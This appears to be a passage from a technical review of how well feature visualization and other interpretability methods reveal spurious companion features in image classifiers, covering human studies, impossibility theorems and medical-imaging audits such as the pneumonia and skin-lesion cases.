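These results are evidence against the idea that visualizations give people a better understanding of causes than photographs do. The optimizer may still find causes, because the visualizations might contain information that participants couldn't use. The results with blurred photographs suggest that the task itself was difficult, since accuracy did not improve even when the reference images indicated the most important patch.

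The square was also large, covering about a sixth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so it could hide a hand, a wrist and half a dumbbell at once. Separating the effect of the arm from that of the dumbbell would require covering only one of them. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape made their test less precise.

Both experiments also used channels in the middle of the network, and participants did not know what these channels were for. An auditor who visualizes the "dumbbell" score already knows that it should rise for dumbbells and only has to find out what else raises it. People might do better at that task, but neither experiment tested it.

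### More networks and less extreme photographs

The first two studies used only InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs were more helpful than visualizations in every network where they tested both. They did not test visualizations of vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

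Weak optimization can't explain the result, because the researchers adjusted the settings for each unit until the visualizations activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset did.

One of the networks was a robust ResNet-50. Its visualizations were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the choice of robust models for screening ImageNet. But even for the robust model, photographs were much more helpful than visualizations. Across the networks, visualizations tended to be less helpful for more accurate classifiers.

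In these trials, the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme photographs, with the strongly activating one at the 99th percentile. In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, about 12,800 would activate the unit more strongly. Even so, accuracy fell almost to chance with visualizations and also fell sharply with reference photographs.

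This could be a problem for an audit. Suppose that, in the constructed collection of 100,000 photographs, a classifier gives its highest "dumbbell" scores to the 1,000 photographs of dumbbells and its next highest to the 4,950 that show an arm but no dumbbell. The photographs of bare arms then lie between about the 94th and 99th percentiles of scores. Visualizations seem to help little in that range, which is where an auditor would need to predict the classifier's response to a bare arm.

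The lower accuracy would be less surprising if units responded to different things at different strengths. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations formed one smooth distribution, with no separate peak among the strongest. But activations with several causes can also form a smooth distribution, and the medium activations of CLIP's "East Africa" neuron seemed to have a different cause from its strongest ones.

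Testing every unit with people would be very expensive. The researchers estimated a cost of about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program. For each of the two photographs, it computes

Δ = (average similarity to the strongly activating reference images) − (average similarity to the weakly activating ones)

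The similarity comes from DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgements. The program then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the photograph that activates the unit strongly and Δ₋ to the other one. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the constant α using a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

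The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across units. They also predicted how well new participants would do. The researchers chose the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and tested 236 new participants on them. The participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the reference images. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). InceptionV1 had the highest average score. Much of the evidence about feature visualization comes from this network, including the activation atlas and the first two human studies. If the ranking also holds for visualizations, units in most other networks will be harder to understand than those studies suggest.

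Neither the score nor the human task it imitates shows whether a person could tell if a unit was responding to an arm or a dumbbell. An exploratory comparison also found no systematic difference between original units and sparse autoencoder features, although in vision transformers people rated such features higher.

Nearly all these measurements come from overlapping teams in Tübingen that used similar tasks and versions of one visualization method. A newer method such as MACO might reduce the advantage of photographs. In a study by Fel and colleagues, MACO helped volunteers more than the Fourier method did.

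### Comparing activations layer by layer

Another way to test a visualization is to check whether the network processes it like a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues made visualizations for the class scores of InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). A good visualization for "cat", for example, should activate units for paws, because photographs of cats do.

They recorded the activations of each layer and compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations from lowest to highest. For each layer, they computed three average similarities:

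- a, between photographs of the same category
- b, between photographs of different categories
- v, between the visualization for a category and photographs of that category.

They then put the results on a scale where 1 means that a visualization resembles photographs of its category as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other categories do:

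normalized similarity = (v − b)/(a − b)

For example, if a is 0.50, b is 0.30 and v is 0.32, the normalized similarity is 0.1.

Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the result was close to 0. In these layers, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the optimizer directly raises the class score, which the last layers determine. Other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

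Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualization might have different colours and edges from a photograph, but they expected the two to produce similar activations in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

The check is good evidence that the network processes a visualization differently from a typical photograph of the same category. It is less clear whether this difference makes the visualization useless for finding companion features, because the comparison covers all the units in a layer, and most of them may have nothing to do with dumbbells. A visualization could activate the few units that respond to forearms, just as a photograph would, but differ from photographs in hundreds of others. An auditor could investigate this by erasing the arm from both a visualization and a photograph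 and comparing which units change.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a visualization that passes it with a high similarity could still be misleading.

### What can be inferred from a maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no refinement of activation maximization can guarantee good predictions for every network, because a function's maximum and minimum do not determine its other values.

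Suppose a perfect optimizer finds the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and returns both values. An auditor who wants to predict the unit's activation for another image can always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

According to the theorem, for any prediction method the auditor chooses, there is a function with the same maximum and minimum for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that no method is even guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

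Both theorems still hold if the auditor knows that the function is a neural network trained in the standard way, that it is made of linear pieces, or that it never falls when an input rises. Exact prediction is guaranteed only in trivial cases, such as a constant function or a straight line with one input. If the auditor knows that the activation changes slowly enough as the image changes, they can tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but can't predict it accurately.

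A constructed example shows how this affects an audit. Let *d* be the amount of dumbbell in an image and *r* the amount of arm, each between 0 and 1. Three units respond as follows:

| Image | (d + r)/2 | min(d, r) | 0.95d + 0.05r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dumbbell alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Arm alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three units reach their maximum of 1 when the image shows a dumbbell and an arm, so a perfect optimizer would produce the same image for each. But with an arm alone, the unit that averages the two gives 0.5, the one that requires both gives 0, and the one that depends almost entirely on the dumbbell gives 0.05. With a dumbbell alone, the unit that requires both gives 0 and the one that depends almost entirely on the dumbbell gives 0.95, so the shared image can't be used to predict even whether a unit's activation will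 be high or low.

A prior can reveal some of these differences. If the optimizer subtracts a penalty of (d² + r²)/2, the image for the third unit has d = 0.95 and r = 0.05, and the arm almost disappears. But the images for the other two units are still identical, with d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, so the auditor couldn't tell whether an arm is enough to activate the unit by itself or matters only when it accompanies a dumbbell. In Neuhaus and colleagues' terms, this could be the difference between a harmful companion feature and a harmless one.

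The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show how often predictions fail in practice. It allows for any function that fits what the auditor knows and any possible image, including images no camera would produce. The participants who chose the right photograph 82% of the time evidently learned something from the visualizations. Real units may be more regular than the theorem assumes, but an auditor can't tell from the maximum alone whether a particular unit is.

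Geirhos and colleagues also show that a model's owner can alter its visualizations without noticeably changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, can't rely on the visualizations.

### Exploratory use and real examples

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. In the example of the three units, a visualization that contains an arm is a good reason to test the units on arms. Photographs of a bare arm and of a dumbbell on a rack would then be enough to distinguish the units.

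Carter and colleagues used pasted patches, and Neuhaus and colleagues used photographs of bird feeders. Both teams measured a network's responses directly, so they did not have to assume that a visualization predicts those responses.

Exploration still depends on people reading the images correctly. An auditor who mistakes a forearm for part of the dumbbell has no reason to test for forearms with real photographs, so the mistake will remain. A companion feature that doesn't appear in the visualization will also go untested. The low agreement between participants in the study with covered photographs suggests that an audit should have several people describe each image independently.

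Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, including real examples from the dataset. Real examples and visualizations might complement each other, since photographs are easier to understand and visualizations might separate an arm from a dumbbell. But in the study with covered photographs, participants who saw both kinds of image did no better than those who saw only one. This is weak evidence against combining them for an audit, because the covered squares were too large to show whether participants had separated two neighbouring objects. Real examples also don't protect against a dishonest owner, since Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that they can be manipulated too.

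### Matching the activations of photographs

A more ambitious response is to change the method so that the network processes the generated images more like photographs. Prototype Generation, which Tagade and Rumbelow introduced in 2023, still uses activation maximization but aims to produce natural activations. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, it prevents adversarial noise by slightly penalizing fine detail and by applying random shifts, rotations and similar changes to the image. Its three correct answers in the competition show that its images can reveal planted features, but they don't show whether people can use the images to predict activations.

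Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimize an image so that its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, rather than maximizing an activation. For a class score, they use random photographs of the category as references, and for a unit inside the network, they use the patches of photographs that activate it most.

The method compares one channel at a time. It sorts the channel's activations at all positions in the new image, does the same for the reference images, and pairs the values by rank. For example, if the new image has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions and a reference image has 2, 6 and 4, the method pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The optimizer minimizes the average squared difference, which is 1 here because each pair differs by 1. With several reference images, the method averages their sorted values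 before pairing.

Because the method ignores position, the new image can have a different layout from any photograph. But it can't fill with repeated dumbbells, as an ordinary visualization might, because a channel for dumbbells would then be active at far more positions than in the reference images.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three earlier methods, including the Fourier method and MACO, on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report that VITAL's images were easier to understand and that it did better on several measures, including a study with human participants. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make an image for a class score, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

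These are useful improvements, but matching visualizations to photographs brings back the problem of correlations in the dataset. If 90% of the reference photographs for "dumbbell" show an arm, the channels that respond to arms will usually be active in them. The optimizer will therefore tend to add an arm, even if the class score gives arms no weight. A prior that associates arms with dumbbells has the same effect, but here the association comes directly from the photographs.

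Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for units inside the network. In their example, a unit that detects a bird's beak might appear to involve grass, because photographs of birds often contain both. They therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributes to the chosen unit:

matched quantity = activation × relevance

If grass has no relevance to the beak unit, the product is zero in the reference images, so adding grass does not improve the optimizer's objective. The same weighting could remove an arm from the image for a "dumbbell" score that ignores arms. The researchers also tried the weighting on class scores, although their basic method for those scores matches only the activations.

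The image can only be as reliable as the relevance scores, which come from an attribution method. If that method wrongly gives an arm high relevance, VITAL will draw the arm clearly and realistically, and nothing in the image will indicate the mistake. VITAL also optimizes the kind of similarity that Geirhos and colleagues measure, so a good result on their check would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't optimize that similarity. A more informative test would be to train some classifiers to rely on arms and others not to, then measure how often VITAL draws an arm for each.

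## Audits of medical and other applied image models

Audits of models that read X-rays or photographs of moles have no known right answer to check against, unlike audits of networks with a planted feature. In the best-known cases in applied models, researchers found companion features by using attribution maps, using images from other hospitals, or looking through the data, rather than by feature visualization.

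### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture and gives each statistic a weight. Both did very well on test photographs, including those of horses.

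The researchers made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, sharing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 4 and 2. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score.

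The maps marked the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they mostly marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a small text tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's barely changed. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The tag is therefore a harmful companion feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behaviour a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

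People found the tag by reading individual maps, which is too slow for a large collection. The researchers therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute an attribution map for every photograph of a category.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues.
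4. Look for a large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

For "horse", SpRAy found four groups. The classifier used the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding scenery in another. It used the tag in the other two, one made up of upright photographs and the other of wide ones.

SpRAy only recovered what people had already seen in the horse photographs, but it revealed that the neural network had learned to use the padding around aeroplane pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing how the software padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they looked through maps for all 20 categories by hand.

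The two separate groups for one tag suggest a limitation of SpRAy, which compares where the relevance lies in the picture. A tag or a border is always in much the same place, but the arms in dumbbell photographs could be anywhere, so their maps would probably be scattered over many groups.

### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

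Each score in the table is an AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it. The networks were not trained on any of the test X-rays.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

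The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled test is easier because it includes comparisons between a patient with pneumonia at one hospital and a patient without it at the other. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore scores about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

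A network can follow the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained one to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. They then made activation maps on a grid of 49 regions. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. But in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The network seems to also use differences in equipment, processing or image compression that affect the whole image. The maps may exaggerate how widespread these clues are, because a unit in the last layer also receives information from well outside its own region.

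These results do not show that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, because its lower score in Indiana could also come from different patients or labels. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. To test whether the network used the hospital, Zech and colleagues assembled new sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

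| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between the hospitals grew, the network did better on X-rays from those hospitals and worse on X-rays from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

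Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could also identify which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

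In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found a similar problem in COVID-19 models. The models were highly accurate on X-rays from sources used in training but performed poorly on X-rays from new sources. They suggest that the networks can pick up differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

Feature visualization would probably not have revealed that the model was detecting the hospital. An optimized image might show the metal token, but a difference in image compression has no recognisable shape, and the usual priors suppress such fine detail.

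### Patches, charts and ink beside skin lesions

Many skin-cancer classifiers are trained on the ISIC archive, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions from several medical groups. Some show large coloured patches on the skin. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), these photographs come from a study of moles in children, which placed the patches next to healthy lesions.

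*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that one version of the collection has 2,284 malignant and 19,370 benign lesions, and that 9,209 of the benign ones (48%) have patches. If no malignant lesion has a patch, then a patch is enough to classify a lesion as benign, while 18% of the photographs without a patch show a malignant lesion. This association is stronger than the one between bird feeders and hummingbirds in ImageNet's photographs.

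*Patchnet* (2017) describes an early sign of trouble, a Grad-CAM attribution map that marked bandages beside two benign lesions as signs of cancer. A classifier would be expected to learn the opposite from such data. An auditor could not tell from the map alone whether the network had learned something unexpected or the map had located the right object but misrepresented its effect on the prediction.

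Comparing photographs with and without patches confirmed that classifiers relied on the patches. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, an ordinarily trained classifier misclassified about half of the benign lesions as malignant when the patches were removed. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) likewise notes that standard networks depend on the patch and lose accuracy on benign lesions without one.

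Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, also tested whether a VGG16 network relied on a companion feature, in this case the colour calibration chart. They used inpainting, which fills in part of a picture realistically, to insert charts into photographs that had none. This test requires only the classifier's output, but the auditor must already suspect the chart.

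Surgical ink has the opposite effect to a patch. A classifier might miss a melanoma that has a plaster beside it, but ink would make it send people for unnecessary treatment. Doctors draw on the skin around lesions they find suspicious, so a network could plausibly learn to treat ink as evidence of cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which a network rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there were skin markings next to them, which significantly increased false alarms.

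### Auditing a melanoma model by unit

Tests for patches or ink start with one suspected companion feature. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to check all the units in a layer at once and label them automatically.

For each unit, SemanticLens collects the real photographs that activate it most, typically 30, and uses a relative of LRP to crop them to the parts that contribute to the activation. CLIP or a similar model then converts each crop into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, ϑₖ, represents unit k. Since the same model converts words into lists of numbers, an auditor can type "watermark" and get the units whose averages are most similar to the list for that word.

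For an audit, someone writes two lists of terms, one of valid features and one of companions. Each unit gets a score for each list:

aₖ = max over the terms v of [ s(v, ϑₖ) − s(v₀, ϑₖ) ]

where s is cosine similarity and v₀ stands for an empty description. A unit with a positive score for the companion list and a large influence on the class score is a warning sign. If a unit matches neither list, a person has to look at its crops.

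Dreyer and colleagues first tried this on a ResNet-50 and the ImageNet category "ox". Several influential units matched none of their terms, and in the crops for these units they found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, who often appear in the photographs with oxen. They then generated pictures of these companions without an ox. With only a person, a palm tree or a cart in the picture, the network looked safe, because its "ox" score separated these pictures from photographs of oxen almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.98). But with all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half the pictures.

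In all 26 further categories checked, at least one influential unit responded to a companion or to the background, such as snow for "shovel". Neuhaus and colleagues found a much lower share of affected categories, but they counted only companions that could trigger the category alone.

For the melanoma audit, the researchers used a VGG-16 trained on ISIC photographs and a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. They took the valid terms from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. For example, "ragged border" stood for B and "blue-white veil" for C. A single photograph can't show whether a lesion is evolving, so they used "crusty surface" for E. The companion terms, which included hairs, plasters, rulers and reddish skin, came from earlier reports of such faults.

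Some units matched clinical signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. Others matched a ruler, a blue plaster or red skin. The plaster and red-skin units strongly influenced the "not melanoma" class, while the ruler units had slightly more influence on "melanoma". The researchers labelled 40 of the layer's 512 units as spurious.

To confirm the result, they pasted rulers and plasters from other photographs onto clean ones, or gave the skin a red tint. Even after they switched off the 40 units, the network remained highly sensitive to these changes, and the red tint still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. The audit had therefore found real companion features, but only part of how the network detects them. The rest of the detection may be spread over units that also respond to other things.

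The effect of the red tint is also puzzling because, if red skin counts as evidence against melanoma, the tint should have made the network more accurate on the harmless lesions. Perhaps the network responds differently to a uniform artificial tint than to naturally red skin. Either way, the label "red skin" was not enough to predict the effect of making the skin redder.

The ruler shows why the lists require medical judgement. Diameter is one of the five criteria, and a ruler is often the only indication of size in a close-up. A unit that detects rulers could help the model estimate diameter, or the model could just be using the ruler as a sign that a doctor was worried enough to measure the lesion. Pasting in a ruler from another photograph helps to distinguish these uses, because its presence shouldn't raise the melanoma score of an unchanged lesion.

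SemanticLens is closely related to feature visualization, because both are used to find what activates a unit. But Dreyer and colleagues chose real photographs because optimized images often look unlike anything in the training data. The photographs need careful cropping, since a bad crop could include a plaster that the unit ignores. Dreyer and colleagues did not yet have their usual cropping method for vision transformers, so they used maps of where the unit was active. Han and colleagues found that such maps can miss the cause of an activation, so labels for vision transformers need more checking.

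### Companion features learned without labels

A hospital with few images of a new disease may start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from other images. The hospital then trains only a small classifier on top. Any companion feature in the foundation model can pass to every classifier built on it.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, they combined 2,597 older NIH X-rays, all without COVID-19, with 535 from a newer public collection that included 342 positive cases. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's features reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH test X-ray correctly, but in the newer collection it gave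 false alarms for 40% of the X-rays without COVID-19 (10 of only 25).

Foundation models have no class score to explain, so the researchers explained similarity. If Φ(x) is the model's list of features for picture x, the similarity of two pictures is the dot product Φ(x) · Φ(x′). Their method, BiLRP, divides this number among pairs of regions, one from each picture. For two COVID-positive X-rays, most of the similarity came from written annotations that appeared on both. Unlike the accuracy comparison, this analysis did not require knowing which collection an X-ray came from.

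The annotations are a plausible cause of the false alarms, because patients with and without COVID-19 in the newer collection could have similar writing on their X-rays. But every positive case came from that collection, so the classifier may also have used other signs of where an X-ray came from, as the pneumonia networks did.

The evidence is clearer for ordinary photographs. Using BiLRP, researchers found that CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. They then added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck. The accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. The accuracy of two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, hardly changed.

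SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. They learn by matching differently cropped versions of the same picture, and a person in the middle of a photograph makes the match easy. In pictures of people holding fish, their representations captured the person and little of the fish. On a test set limited to photographs with people and balanced across kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such faults come less from the data than from how the models learn. If so, an auditor can't predict them by counting what appears in the training photographs.

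Another case comes from factory inspection, where a simple detector called D2Neighbors flags a product as defective if its picture differs too much, pixel by pixel, from pictures of good products. Attribution maps for separate levels of detail showed that the detector relied partly on fine noise in the background. When the researchers resized the pictures with better software, which smooths away such noise, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

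*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in defect detection of this kind when Kauffmann and colleagues described their work as the first to show them in unsupervised learning. Every detector in the 2020 study sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

### What the methods need and what they would miss

| Method | What an auditor needs | What it is likely to miss |
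|---|---|---|
| Reading attribution maps | The model's internals and pictures that contain the companion | Signals spread over the whole picture, and anything in pictures nobody opens |
| Clustering the maps (SpRAy) | The same, for a whole category | Companions that move around |
| Testing on outside data | Labelled pictures from other places | Companions that are present everywhere |
| Pasting or removing an object | A suspected companion and the model's output | Anything the auditor hasn't thought of |
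| Labelling units (SemanticLens) | The model's internals, many pictures, an image-and-text model that knows the field, and expert terms | Features spread over many units |
| Visualizing a class score | The model's internals | Faint features, and ones without a recognisable shape |

Testing on outside data is the only one of these methods that can expose a fault without access to the model's internals or a suspicion about the cause, but it also gives the least information about what the fault is. The results from Indiana showed that something was wrong, and the hospital detector and the artificial patient groups were needed to identify it. Labelled medical images from elsewhere can also be hard to get, and with 39 cases of a disease, even a large drop in performance may be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

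Visualizing a class score would work well for the coloured patches, which are large, simple and strongly tied to one class, like the planted patches that people could sometimes recognise in optimized images. Visualization would be a poor choice for the factory detector, because a prior that removes fine noise from the image would also remove the companion feature.

Zech and colleagues mention a companion feature that would be difficult for most of these methods. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many of the NIH X-rays labelled with the condition show the drain. A network could learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals might not reveal the problem, because those hospitals use the same drains. An attribution map or an optimized image might show the drain, but the auditor would have to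 know that it is the treatment rather than part of the disease. The auditor could then use X-rays taken before the drain was inserted to check whether the network can recognise a collapsed lung without it.

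## Measuring and reducing reliance on a companion feature

Testing a network on X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain shows whether it can detect the condition without that companion feature. A separate test, on X-rays of recovered lungs with a drain still in place, is needed to show whether the drain alone makes the network report a collapse. The same two tests apply to the arm in a feature visualization for "dumbbell".

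### Adding and removing the companion

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) sorts photographs into four groups, according to whether they show the object, the companion, both or neither. It also edits photographs to move them between groups, using the outlines that come with collections such as COCO. It removes an object or companion by painting over it, and adds one by copying its pixels from another photograph. Removing a companion leaves the object untouched.

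Two constructed classifiers show why an auditor needs more than one of these edits. The first gives a high "dumbbell" score if it detects either a dumbbell or an arm, and the second does so only if it detects both.

| Photograph | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 1 | 1 |
| Dumbbell alone | 1 | 0 |
| Arm alone | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Erasing the arm from a photograph of the object and an arm leaves the first classifier's score at 1 but lowers the second's to 0. Adding an arm to a photograph of an empty room raises the first classifier's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 0. Removal tests whether a classifier can recognize the object without the companion, and addition tests whether the companion alone causes a false positive. An auditor who tried only one edit would miss the fault in one of the classifiers.

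An audit's result can also depend on whether it measures the network's score or only its prediction. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in small photographs containing eight artificial signals, such as a coloured border and a tint. A test that counted changed predictions found no signals in three of five runs, because when one signal was changed, the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that measured changes in the score found all eight. The work is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory, write the code and draft the text, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

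### How edits can mislead

Pasting a companion feature into a photograph also hides whatever was there before. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. When they put a similar transparent watermark on every ImageNet test photograph, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

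With the watermark added, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, and the average probability of "carton" over all photographs rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. These increases are better evidence that the network associates watermarks with cartons than that drop in accuracy, which alone could mean only that the watermark makes objects harder to recognise. The average probability of "carton" rose much less than accuracy fell, so many of the new errors were probably labels other than "carton".

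Removing objects from images causes similar problems. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that covering exactly the object leaves its outline visible, so a network could still recognise a bird from its shape. Covering the bird with a rectangle hides the outline but can also hide much of the scene.

Noise preserves more of the picture. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added it to either the object or the background, using outlines drawn by paid workers. If A is a network's accuracy with a noisy background, B its accuracy with a noisy object, and m the average of the two, their measure is

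relative foreground sensitivity = (A − B) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, the result is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. With accuracies of 95% and 85%, the gap is half as large, but the result is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, because the higher average leaves less room for a gap. The measure shows whether the network depends more on the object or the background, but not which part of the background matters. Transformers depended relatively more on the object as the noise increased, so a comparison between networks can also change with the amount of noise.

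Image generators make more natural edits, but they may change the wrong thing or nothing relevant. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network that had learned to propose edits painted over the object itself, and CLIP, which was supposed to reject such edits, accepted 79% to 92% of them. Another editor damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of its accepted edits changed the type of background. If an auditor used such an editor to remove an arm and the score stayed the same, the arm might still be in the image.

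The result also depends on the choice of control. Alavi first compared suspicious edits with minor changes, such as flipping the picture. Under this comparison, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as exchanging one background for another of the same type, also seemed to reveal a companion feature. When Alavi used placebo edits as the control, none of the 30 did. To test arms, an auditor could paste in either an arm or a table leg of the same size and see whether the arm raises the "dumbbell" score more.

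### Comparing unedited photographs

Real photographs of the companion alone, such as those in Spurious ImageNet, avoid these artefacts. They directly test whether a companion is harmful, but they don't measure how much a network's accuracy depends on the companion when the object is present.

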